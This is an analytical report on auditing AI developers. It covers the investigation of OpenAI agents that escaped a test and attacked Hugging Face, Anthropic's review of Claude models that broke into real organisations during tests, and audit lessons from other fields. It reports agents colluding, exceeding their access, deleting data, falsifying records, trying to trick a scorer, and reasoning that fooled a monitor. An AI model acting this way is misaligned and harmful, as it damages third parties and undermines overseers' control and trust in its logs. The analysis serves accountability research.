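None of the seven questions asks whether OpenAI met a requirement, so this was a fact-finding investigation and not an audit in the strict sense. The agreement with OpenAI excluded:

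- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the agents compromised the systems they entered;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI has said that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. The investigators did not examine either of these, because they fell outside the dates the investigation covered.

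Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that OpenAI found compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The July 4 outage was an earlier warning. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the software store, but a day after the restart, agents were exchanging messages through the new store. An auditor would want to know who approved the restart, what that person knew and whether anyone had tested the repair. Wijk and colleagues did not address those questions because they concern OpenAI's safeguards.

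### An investigation by one of the models involved

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could read what the model had written, but could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation.

The investigators also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, although that model had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), far more than three people could read in six days. The team used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and the copies produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to accept much of the rest unchecked.

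Wijk and colleagues describe three dangers in this method. The AI analysts made mistakes, some of which the team took a while to catch. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its conduct look more innocent or its achievements more impressive. They might also have lied. The team noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

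Critics considered the team too small and the questions too narrow. They objected most strongly to the choice of analyst, because a model willing to cooperate with the attackers might also cover for them. Although METR took no payment, some doubted that the investigation was independent at all, because OpenAI controlled access and could redact non-public information. They wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate a plane crash without the airline's invitation.

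The investigators acknowledged most of these limits in their report. They also argued that work on this scale could not have been done in the time without AI, and that bringing in outsiders while OpenAI was still investigating set an excellent precedent. OpenAI invited them back twice, which supports their view that its staff were cooperative.

The objection about scope is the most serious, because more time or a different analyst would not have answered questions that OpenAI had excluded. The choice of analyst would be easier to fix. Investigators could have another company's model repeat part of the analysis and then read the cases where the two models disagree. This would not remove errors that both models make, but it would make a biased summary easier to notice.

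### Anthropic searches its own records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

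The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner. Outside testing can therefore create risks as well as find them. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

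In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that its first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. In audit terms, the first search had covered an incomplete population. Having to gather evidence for an outsider helped expose the error before METR had examined anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic's published assessment does not cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, but the company plans to assess it too.

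| Model | What happened | Runs | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | 1 | Ignored strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | 4 | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that the attack was allowed |
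| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on realising that they were real | 1 | Misread the evidence in a way that favoured continuing |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | 1 | Not yet examined in the same depth |

Unlike OpenAI's agents, each of these models worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, which helps explain Opus 4.7's mistake but not Mythos 5's conduct.

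### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it attacked were simulated, and Anthropic took those statements as evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after running experiments.

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident, without the preceding text, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system.

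Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. The internal research model had stopped its attack in the actual incident, but it continued in most of the experimental reruns, which made it look less reassuring.

In the experiments, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 had received considerable evidence and discounted it.

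The Mythos 5 case is a reason to be cautious about the motives attributed to the agents in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues inferred those motives from what the agents wrote. Without the main model, they could not test whether an agent would still have joined the attack if, for example, it had known that the scorer did not read transcripts.

Anthropic's tests of its monitors also support the investigators' worry about AI analysts. One monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the systems were simulated. It caught the other incidents Anthropic tested. The company's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught all of them.

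Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This suggests some improvement, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

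Anthropic had strong reasons to look for a favourable explanation, which makes its harsher second account more credible. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. But Anthropic was still assessing its own models. It could not identify a single root cause in its training, and it acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

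### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR's investigation will cover all four incidents. Anthropic says the agreement allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. The work was initially planned to last eight weeks, and the two organisations can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

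These terms are much broader than those of the Hugging Face investigation. For instance, METR could look for milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier tests, which would help show whether Anthropic missed a warning.

METR's *Updates* lists no report on the four incidents. Its latest entry, dated November 5, 2026, is a review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

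### What should an investigation ask?

METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it agreed on the seven questions with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators should first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly, and assess whether the developer's remedies would address that cause.

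The Hugging Face investigation covered much of the first part and none of the second. The table compares the access METR wants with what OpenAI provided.

| Access in METR's proposal | Purpose | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved | See whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations | Not possible for the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
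| Interviews with staff | Learn what the records leave out | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data | Find out how often similar incidents occurred in training | Training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Test whether those parts caused the behaviour | Training was out of scope |

METR considers the last type of experiment helpful for an especially thorough investigation. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI are easiest to defend as a narrower first stage. METR has since agreed to do two more assessments there. ITPro reports that these will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so they may not answer the remaining questions about July.

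Investigators also need a way to organise possible causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They divide the causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from the agent's design and training, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools.
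- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, including the task, the tools available and the information the agent receives.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Suppose an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The hidden text is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter such text is a system factor. The agent's failure to recognise that the instructions did not come from its user could count as a cognitive error. Separating the causes shows that several people could have prevented the incident. For example, the developer could have added a filter, and whoever deployed the agent could have blocked untrustworthy sites.

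The framework makes the gaps in the evidence about the Hugging Face attack easier to see. Wijk and colleagues documented contextual factors (the impossible tasks and the shared software store) and a cognitive error (the agents' mistaken idea of the scorer), but they learned much less about system factors. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another so readily, but the investigators could not pursue this.

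None of the framework's three groups is specifically about managers, although the aviation scheme it draws on has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. This is a weakness for an auditor of companies. A decision to restart tests two days after a security investigation began has no obvious place in the framework, but it may matter as much as anything in the model's training. An auditor could add a fourth group for the company's decisions and oversight.

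Ezell and colleagues also list what developers should keep for investigators: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack the agent's reasoning because companies report voluntarily and the material can be sensitive. The false records at OpenAI show that developers also need to prevent agents from changing the logs, since a log is poor evidence if the agent under investigation could have altered it. In an October 2026 post, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

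### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately and ignored or missed signs before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped their test environment. In a statement, Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety. He also described it as one of 80 known incidents.

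The complaint accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about safety. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

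These are allegations, and the published investigation neither proves nor refutes the central one. The July 4 outage gave OpenAI some warning, and OpenAI took some steps in response before the restart. Judging whether those steps were reasonable requires evidence about OpenAI's safeguards and decisions. If the case goes ahead, the state can use the court's procedures to demand internal records on both, which the outside investigators had no power to do.

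## Do incident-driven audits find more than routine ones?

An incident-driven audit usually finds more serious faults than a routine one because the auditor looks where a fault is more likely and also looks harder. So far, the AI cases support only the first reason. People have used incidents to decide where to look, but some of the longest and most thorough examinations of AI developers were planned.

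### Where to look, and how hard

Suppose AI companies run tests at 1,000 sites, and 100 have a serious fault, such as an internet connection that should be closed. A warning sign, perhaps an unexplained outage, appears at 60 of the 100 faulty sites and at 90 of the 900 sound ones. The sign is six times as common at faulty sites (60 per cent against 10 per cent). Of the 150 sites that show it, 60 (40 per cent) are faulty.

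One team carries out routine audits at 20 random sites, of which two are faulty on average. It detects half of all faults, so it finds one. A second team carries out targeted audits at 20 sites with the warning sign, of which eight are faulty on average. This team works more thoroughly and detects 90 per cent of faults, so it finds 7.2.

The second team's yield (findings per audit) is 7.2 times the first team's. The table separates the two reasons for this difference by adding the combinations that neither team tried.

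| | Ordinary method (detects 50%) | Thorough method (detects 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random sites, 2 of them faulty | 1 fault found | 1.8 faults found |
| 20 sites with the warning sign, 8 of them faulty | 4 faults found | 7.2 faults found |

Choosing suspicious sites multiplies the yield by 4 and working more thoroughly multiplies it by 1.8, so the second team finds 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 times as many faults as the first. Most of that advantage comes from the choice of sites, so comparing only the totals could make the second team seem far better at finding faults than it is.

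The gain from selection depends on how much more common the warning sign is at faulty sites than at sound ones. If it were only twice as common, about 18 per cent of the sites showing it would be faulty, and selection would multiply the yield by 1.8 instead of 4. The gain also shrinks as faults become more common. If half of all sites were faulty, even a perfect warning sign could only double the yield.

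This limit matters for AI developers because they share many weaknesses. All twelve safety frameworks that SaferAI rated in December 2025 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. An auditor checking for that promise would have found it missing from any of the twelve, whether or not an incident had prompted the audit.

Yield per audit also doesn't account for time. If a thorough audit takes five times as long as an ordinary one, the second team could have done 100 ordinary audits instead of its 20. It would have found five faults at random sites, or 20 at sites with the warning sign. A regulator that only wants to find the most faults may therefore do best with ordinary audits of sites with the warning sign. Thorough audits are worth the extra time when the regulator needs to know why a fault arose, or when an ordinary audit would have almost no chance of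 detecting it.

### Why neither count gives the true rate

In the example, 10 per cent of sites are faulty. The routine team finds a fault at 5 per cent of the sites it visits, half the true rate, and the targeted team finds one at 36 per cent of its sites, more than three times the true rate.

The routine figure is easier to correct. If the team knows that its method detects half of all faults, it can divide 5 per cent by 0.5 to get 10 per cent. A regulator could measure the detection rate by creating faults on purpose, for instance by opening a connection at a few sites, and counting how many the team notices.

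The same correction doesn't work for the targeted team. Dividing 36 per cent by 0.9 gives 40 per cent, but that is the fault rate only at the 150 sites with the warning sign. Even if the team audited all of those sites with a perfect method, it would find only 60 of the 100 faults. The other 40 are at the 850 sites it never visits.

A small number of routine audits can also mislead by chance. The first team has about a 36 per cent chance of finding no faults in its 20 audits, even though 100 sites are faulty.

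### Six runs in 141,006

Random checks are poor at finding rare events. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. If an auditor had read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one of the six would have been about 4 per cent (1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶).

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to read about 39 per cent of the runs, or roughly 55,000. This share, f, solves (1 − f)⁶ = 0.05.

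Even then, the auditor would probably miss at least one of the three incidents. Four of the six runs were attacks on the same company, and the other two incidents involved one run each. An auditor who read 39 per cent of the runs would have only about a 13 per cent chance of seeing all three. The auditor would have a 39 per cent chance of seeing the incident that later worried Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because it happened in a single run.

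OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test, so Anthropic knew what to look for and did not have to rely on a random sample. It searched its own tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, so neither would have prompted an investigation by complaining.

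Random checks would have worked much better on the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the unapproved message board. Even if there had been 100,000 agents, a random sample of 250 transcripts would have had a 95 per cent chance of including one of those 1,200. But according to Wijk and colleagues, just over 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, and a sample of 250 taken then could easily have missed them. By the time a sample of that size was likely to detect the board, the attack was probably under way.

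An auditor can also look for the cause of a rare event, which may be more common than the event itself. Claude could break into real systems only because tests that should have been sealed off were connected to the internet. If one in ten test environments had such a connection (an invented figure), an auditor who tried to reach the internet from 29 randomly chosen environments would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Anthropic listed checking every internet path before testing among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A routine auditor could do these checks without reading any transcripts.

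### Planned and targeted inspections in other fields

Inspectors in several older fields make both planned and targeted visits, but a simple comparison of what the two kinds of visit find can be misleading. The table gives four American examples.

| Field | Planned or random | Targeted | Difficulty in comparing the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Visits to employers in dangerous industries | Visits after a complaint or accident | The planned visits are also aimed at likely faults |
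| Drug factories | Surveillance visits, which the FDA prioritises with a risk model | "For-cause" visits after specific information about a problem | The same |
| Nursing homes | A regular survey of the whole home | A visit to investigate a complaint | The complaint visit may cover much less |
| Company accounts | Financial audits that the regulator picks at random for review | Financial audits that it picks because they look risky | Few, if the same inspectors use the same methods |

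Counting findings can favour routine visits over those prompted by a complaint. In a nursing home, an inspector on a routine survey might check medicines, meals, staffing and fire safety and record ten minor problems. Another inspector might visit the same home about one complaint of neglect and confirm it. The second inspector has found the more serious fault, despite recording a tenth as many. A fair comparison has to account for severity and how much each inspector examined.

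The review of company accounts comes closest to a fair test because the regulator can change how it selects accounts while reviewing them the same way. Any difference in findings between accounts chosen at random and those chosen for risk would then come mainly from the selection.

Researchers can also vary the inspection method while keeping the selection of sites the same. Daniel Ho did this by having some food inspectors work in pairs, and those inspectors went on to find more violations than the others. No incident had sent either group to worse restaurants, so better practice probably explains the difference.

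Differences in inspectors' habits may produce much bigger gaps in findings, such as the one between nuclear inspectors in the western United States and those in the Southeast. If one group had done mostly routine inspections and the other mostly targeted ones, a reader could easily have mistaken that gap for the effect of targeting.

### New York City: a second look at 32 companies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to hire and promote people. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

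The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and software vendors. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and problems with complaint handling.

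Selection can't explain the gap, because both teams examined the same companies. If all 17 potential cases were real violations, the department had detected only about 6 per cent of the known violations (1 of 18). Some may not have been real, since the Comptroller's team was checking the department's work, which gave it a reason to look for mistakes, and it may have applied the law more strictly. But even if only six of the 17 were real, the department had found one violation in seven. In the invented example, the ordinary method detected half of all faults, which now seems too high for a superficial review.

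The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post a bias audit, according to the Comptroller's statement as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). If a company has posted no audit, a reviewer who looks only at what it publishes can't tell whether it is breaking the law or doesn't use such a tool. A developer that leaves a model out of its own log creates a similar problem.

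The case also shows a weakness of relying on complaints. The Comptroller found that job applicants often did not know an AI tool had screened them, and people who don't know this rarely complain. An inspector who visits only after a complaint would therefore make few visits, even if violations were common. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations to move the department towards looking for violations on its own initiative, and the department committed to adopting most of them.

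Illinois could face a similar problem with AI. An incident can prompt an audit only if someone notices it, and the organisations Claude broke into did not notice the break-ins. So routine audits are needed most for faults that leave no visible victim or whose victims can't tell what caused the harm.

### What kinds of fault has each found at AI companies?

The published AI assessments have no common unit for counting findings. A missing sentence in a safety framework and a break-in by 700 agents would each count as one finding, so comparing the kinds of fault each type of assessment has found is more useful than comparing totals.

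| Type of finding | Planned assessments | Investigations after incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Breadth:** how many companies share a weakness | Gaps common to twelve safety frameworks; similar risks from agents at four companies | Little, because each covered one company |
| **Cause:** why something happened | General tendencies, such as cheating on hard tasks | Impossible tasks and a mistaken idea of the scorer at OpenAI; reckless and biased reasoning by Claude |
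| **Missing policy** | Many, such as no measurable targets for safeguards | Few, such as test instructions that set no limits on targets |
| **Failed control** | Weak monitoring of agents at Anthropic and OpenAI | Open internet connections; a monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning would have fooled |

Planned assessments have been much better at finding missing policies and weaknesses that several companies share. The raters could use the same 65 questions to assess every framework, whereas someone investigating one attack has little reason to check whether another company has a risk officer. Investigations after incidents have revealed more about causes, because the investigators had a particular sequence of events to explain.

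Both kinds of audit have found failed controls. In a planned three-week exercise, a METR staff member attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing agents and found several new vulnerabilities without a real model having to exploit them first. Vulnerabilities found this way may turn out not to matter in practice, unlike a control that failed in a real incident.

At OpenAI, an audit's scope seems to have affected its findings more than whether an incident prompted it. METR and Redwood staff found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during their pilot review, but the agreement for the Hugging Face investigation excluded the company's safeguards. That investigation, though prompted by a serious containment failure, therefore reported less about failed controls than the pilot did. The pilot began on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped the test, so the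 two reviews may not have been entirely separate.

### Planned work can go deeper

In the invented example, the targeted team was also more thorough, but this hasn't consistently been true of AI audits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, while METR's planned investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks.

Two of METR's planned reviews suggest that greater access helps an auditor judge whether a developer's claims are true. In its May 2026 review, METR criticised Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not settle whether the claim was true. Anthropic then gave METR a private version of its next report, from August, and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from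 the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The second conclusion is more useful because it concerns the models rather than the quality of the report. METR reached it without an incident to guide it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because Anthropic's models and its report had both changed in the meantime.

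METR's work on the same August report also included a much shallower review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Both reviews were planned and covered the same company in the same few months. A study that grouped them as "routine" and compared their average with the Hugging Face investigation would hide a large difference in depth.

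The public does not necessarily learn more when auditors get more access. Anthropic removed nothing from the lightweight review, but it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it.

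In its spring 2026 assessment of four companies, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also objected to redactions only when they mattered a good deal, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. The number of published findings therefore depends partly on what the company and the assessor agreed to publish.

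### Searches that found nothing new

A search prompted by an incident elsewhere may find nothing. After the break-ins at other organisations became public, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own model evaluations had found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party during them. The result is preliminary, and METR was examining its own work.

In its second search, Anthropic widened its review from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, roughly 3,400 times as many, and found no further incident as severe as the four it already knew about. The first search had concentrated on cybersecurity tests, where a break-in was most likely. Most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, such as training and tests unrelated to hacking, so the number of incidents found per transcript was bound to fall.

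This second search was still worthwhile because, without it, Anthropic could not tell whether the known incidents were the only ones or just the first it had found. An auditor who examines only suspicious cases can't answer that question, however many incidents they find.

### Did the spring assessment anticipate July?

Routine assessments would be more valuable if they warned of the kind of incident that later occurred. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR warned in its four-company assessment of small rogue deployments and said it expected the danger to grow within months.

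METR's earlier findings closely matched the motive for July's attack on Hugging Face. METR had found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to complete hard tasks, and in July many agents with impossible tasks attacked the company to learn how to trick the scorer. METR had also flagged a risk of "collusion", according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, and in July hundreds of agents worked together.

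METR had studied agents that companies used for their own work, whereas the agents in July were taking a test. The July agents also don't neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started them and knew they were running, but it did not know that about 700 of them had begun a project of their own.

The attack surprised at least one investigator who knew METR's work closely. In Planned Obsolescence's personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigator described it as "absolutely wild" and called it a major warning shot. An expert can expect some kind of misbehaviour and still be surprised by its form or scale.

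On balance, METR anticipated this general kind of incident, but not the specifics. It deserves some credit for naming the main motive and correctly expecting the danger to increase. But it gave no probabilities, and its broad warning that agents may act without permission would have fitted many incidents. To prevent this one, OpenAI needed a more specific warning, such as that agents in separate tests could reach one another through a shared software store.

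Anthropic's routine tests detected the general behaviour but not how severe it could become. By September, when it published its analysis of the break-ins, Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour in its reports on its models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified fixing prices in a simulated business although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Some of these reports may have come after the first break-in, in January 2026, so they can't all be counted as warnings. Anthropic had also never given a model a hacking test with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Because of the incidents, it has since added one to its routine testing.

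Timing also limited the spring assessment. METR examined the companies between mid-February and mid-March, so it could not have found the unapproved message boards that OpenAI says agents began using during training in May. If a fault appears at a random time and causes harm two months later, an auditor who visits once a year has a one in six chance of arriving in between. Visiting every three months raises the chance to two in three.

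### What so few cases can't show

The AI cases can't give a ratio like the 7.2 in the example. An investigation after an incident begins with at least one known fault. If that fault counted as a finding, every such investigation would find something, so only what the investigators add should count. At OpenAI, they established the agents' main motive and discovered that agents had falsified records, but they did not discover the attack. Anthropic's first search is a better test because another company's incident prompted it, and Anthropic did not yet know of any break-ins by its own models.

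The incidents aren't independent of one another. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that within six months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents involving tests overseen by one contractor, Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said his staff had not set up the isolation as intended. Part of the cause was therefore the same at all four companies, and one routine audit of Irregular's test environments could have protected them all.

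Lahav's explanation is convenient for the developers because it places the fault in the test setup rather than the models. It may explain the open connections, but it doesn't explain the recklessness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.

METR staff took part in most of the assessments with inside access, both planned and incident-driven, so a habit or blind spot of METR's could affect both groups. The companies also decided whether to let assessors in, so a company with something serious to hide could refuse both kinds of audit and be missing from both groups.

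More incidents at the same few companies would not solve these problems, but auditors could compare the two approaches within a single developer, which may have hundreds of test environments. An auditor could pick 30 environments at random and another 30 with a warning sign, such as an outage or unexplained network traffic, and give both groups to the same team without revealing which is which. If the team runs the same tests on all 60, any difference in findings beyond chance would come from how the environments were chosen. A second, more thorough team could then repeat the work on the same environments to measure how much the first had missed.

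## When can a clean audit report mislead?

A clean audit report, one with no serious findings, can mislead because the auditor reported falsely, often to keep a client, or because the report is accurate but leaves out something important. A field experiment on pollution audits in India provides strong evidence about false reports. In AI, omission has been the bigger concern so far, because companies control much of what outside assessors can see and publish.

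### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits each factory in three seasons to measure pollution and reports the results to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. They ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories, of which 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

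1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. In the first year, this was 45,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $900.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on surprise visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

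Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a full audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. When the researchers sent engineers to check, they found that 29 per cent of audits in the old system falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, with many of the false readings just under it.

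Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely in this way, which brought the rate down to about 6 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, which can include cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

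False audit reports were common in Gujarat even though it already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. California's independence rules for AI auditors could fail in the same way if nobody checks the auditors' work.

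Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no surprise checks, and an auditor known for leniency would still win more clients if assignment weren't random. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

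### Would the same reforms work for AI?

The easiest change to copy would be central payment, in which a regulator collects a fee from every frontier developer and pays auditors a fixed amount. But an AI assessor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR takes no payment, yet it discloses, in a statement quoted by NPR, that free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". A central fund could buy computing power, but it couldn't provide access to an unreleased model unless the law required the company to grant it.

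Random assignment works less well when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If a regulator picked one of the 42 at random every year, a factory would have about a 7 per cent chance of meeting a particular firm at least once in the next three years. With only three qualified AI assessors, a developer's chance of meeting a particular assessor again would be 70 per cent. An assessor would still have some reason to be lenient, because both sides would expect to deal with each other again.

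An auditor with few clients also depends more on each one. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 factories, so a fully booked team that lost one would lose about 7 per cent of its work, while an AI assessor with three clients would lose a third. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

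Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid because there are so few specialists. Accenture, whose staff will assess Anthropic from the inside, also promotes Anthropic's products to business customers. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

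Surprise checks would work for parts of an AI audit such as dates, access logs and counts from transcripts. Suppose an auditor falsifies five results on a long checklist, and a second auditor rechecks each result with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance of catching at least one false result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Surprise checks would work less well for judgements, because a regulator that paid auditors for agreeing might only teach them to give the same safe answer.

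Better reports also help only if someone acts on them. The regulator in Gujarat often punished factories when it had evidence of violations. In Illinois, the fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue, so accurate audits alone may not change the developer's behaviour much.

### The companies' rights over METR's spring report

METR's spring 2026 pilot assessment of four developers depended on the companies' cooperation. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR describes as a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

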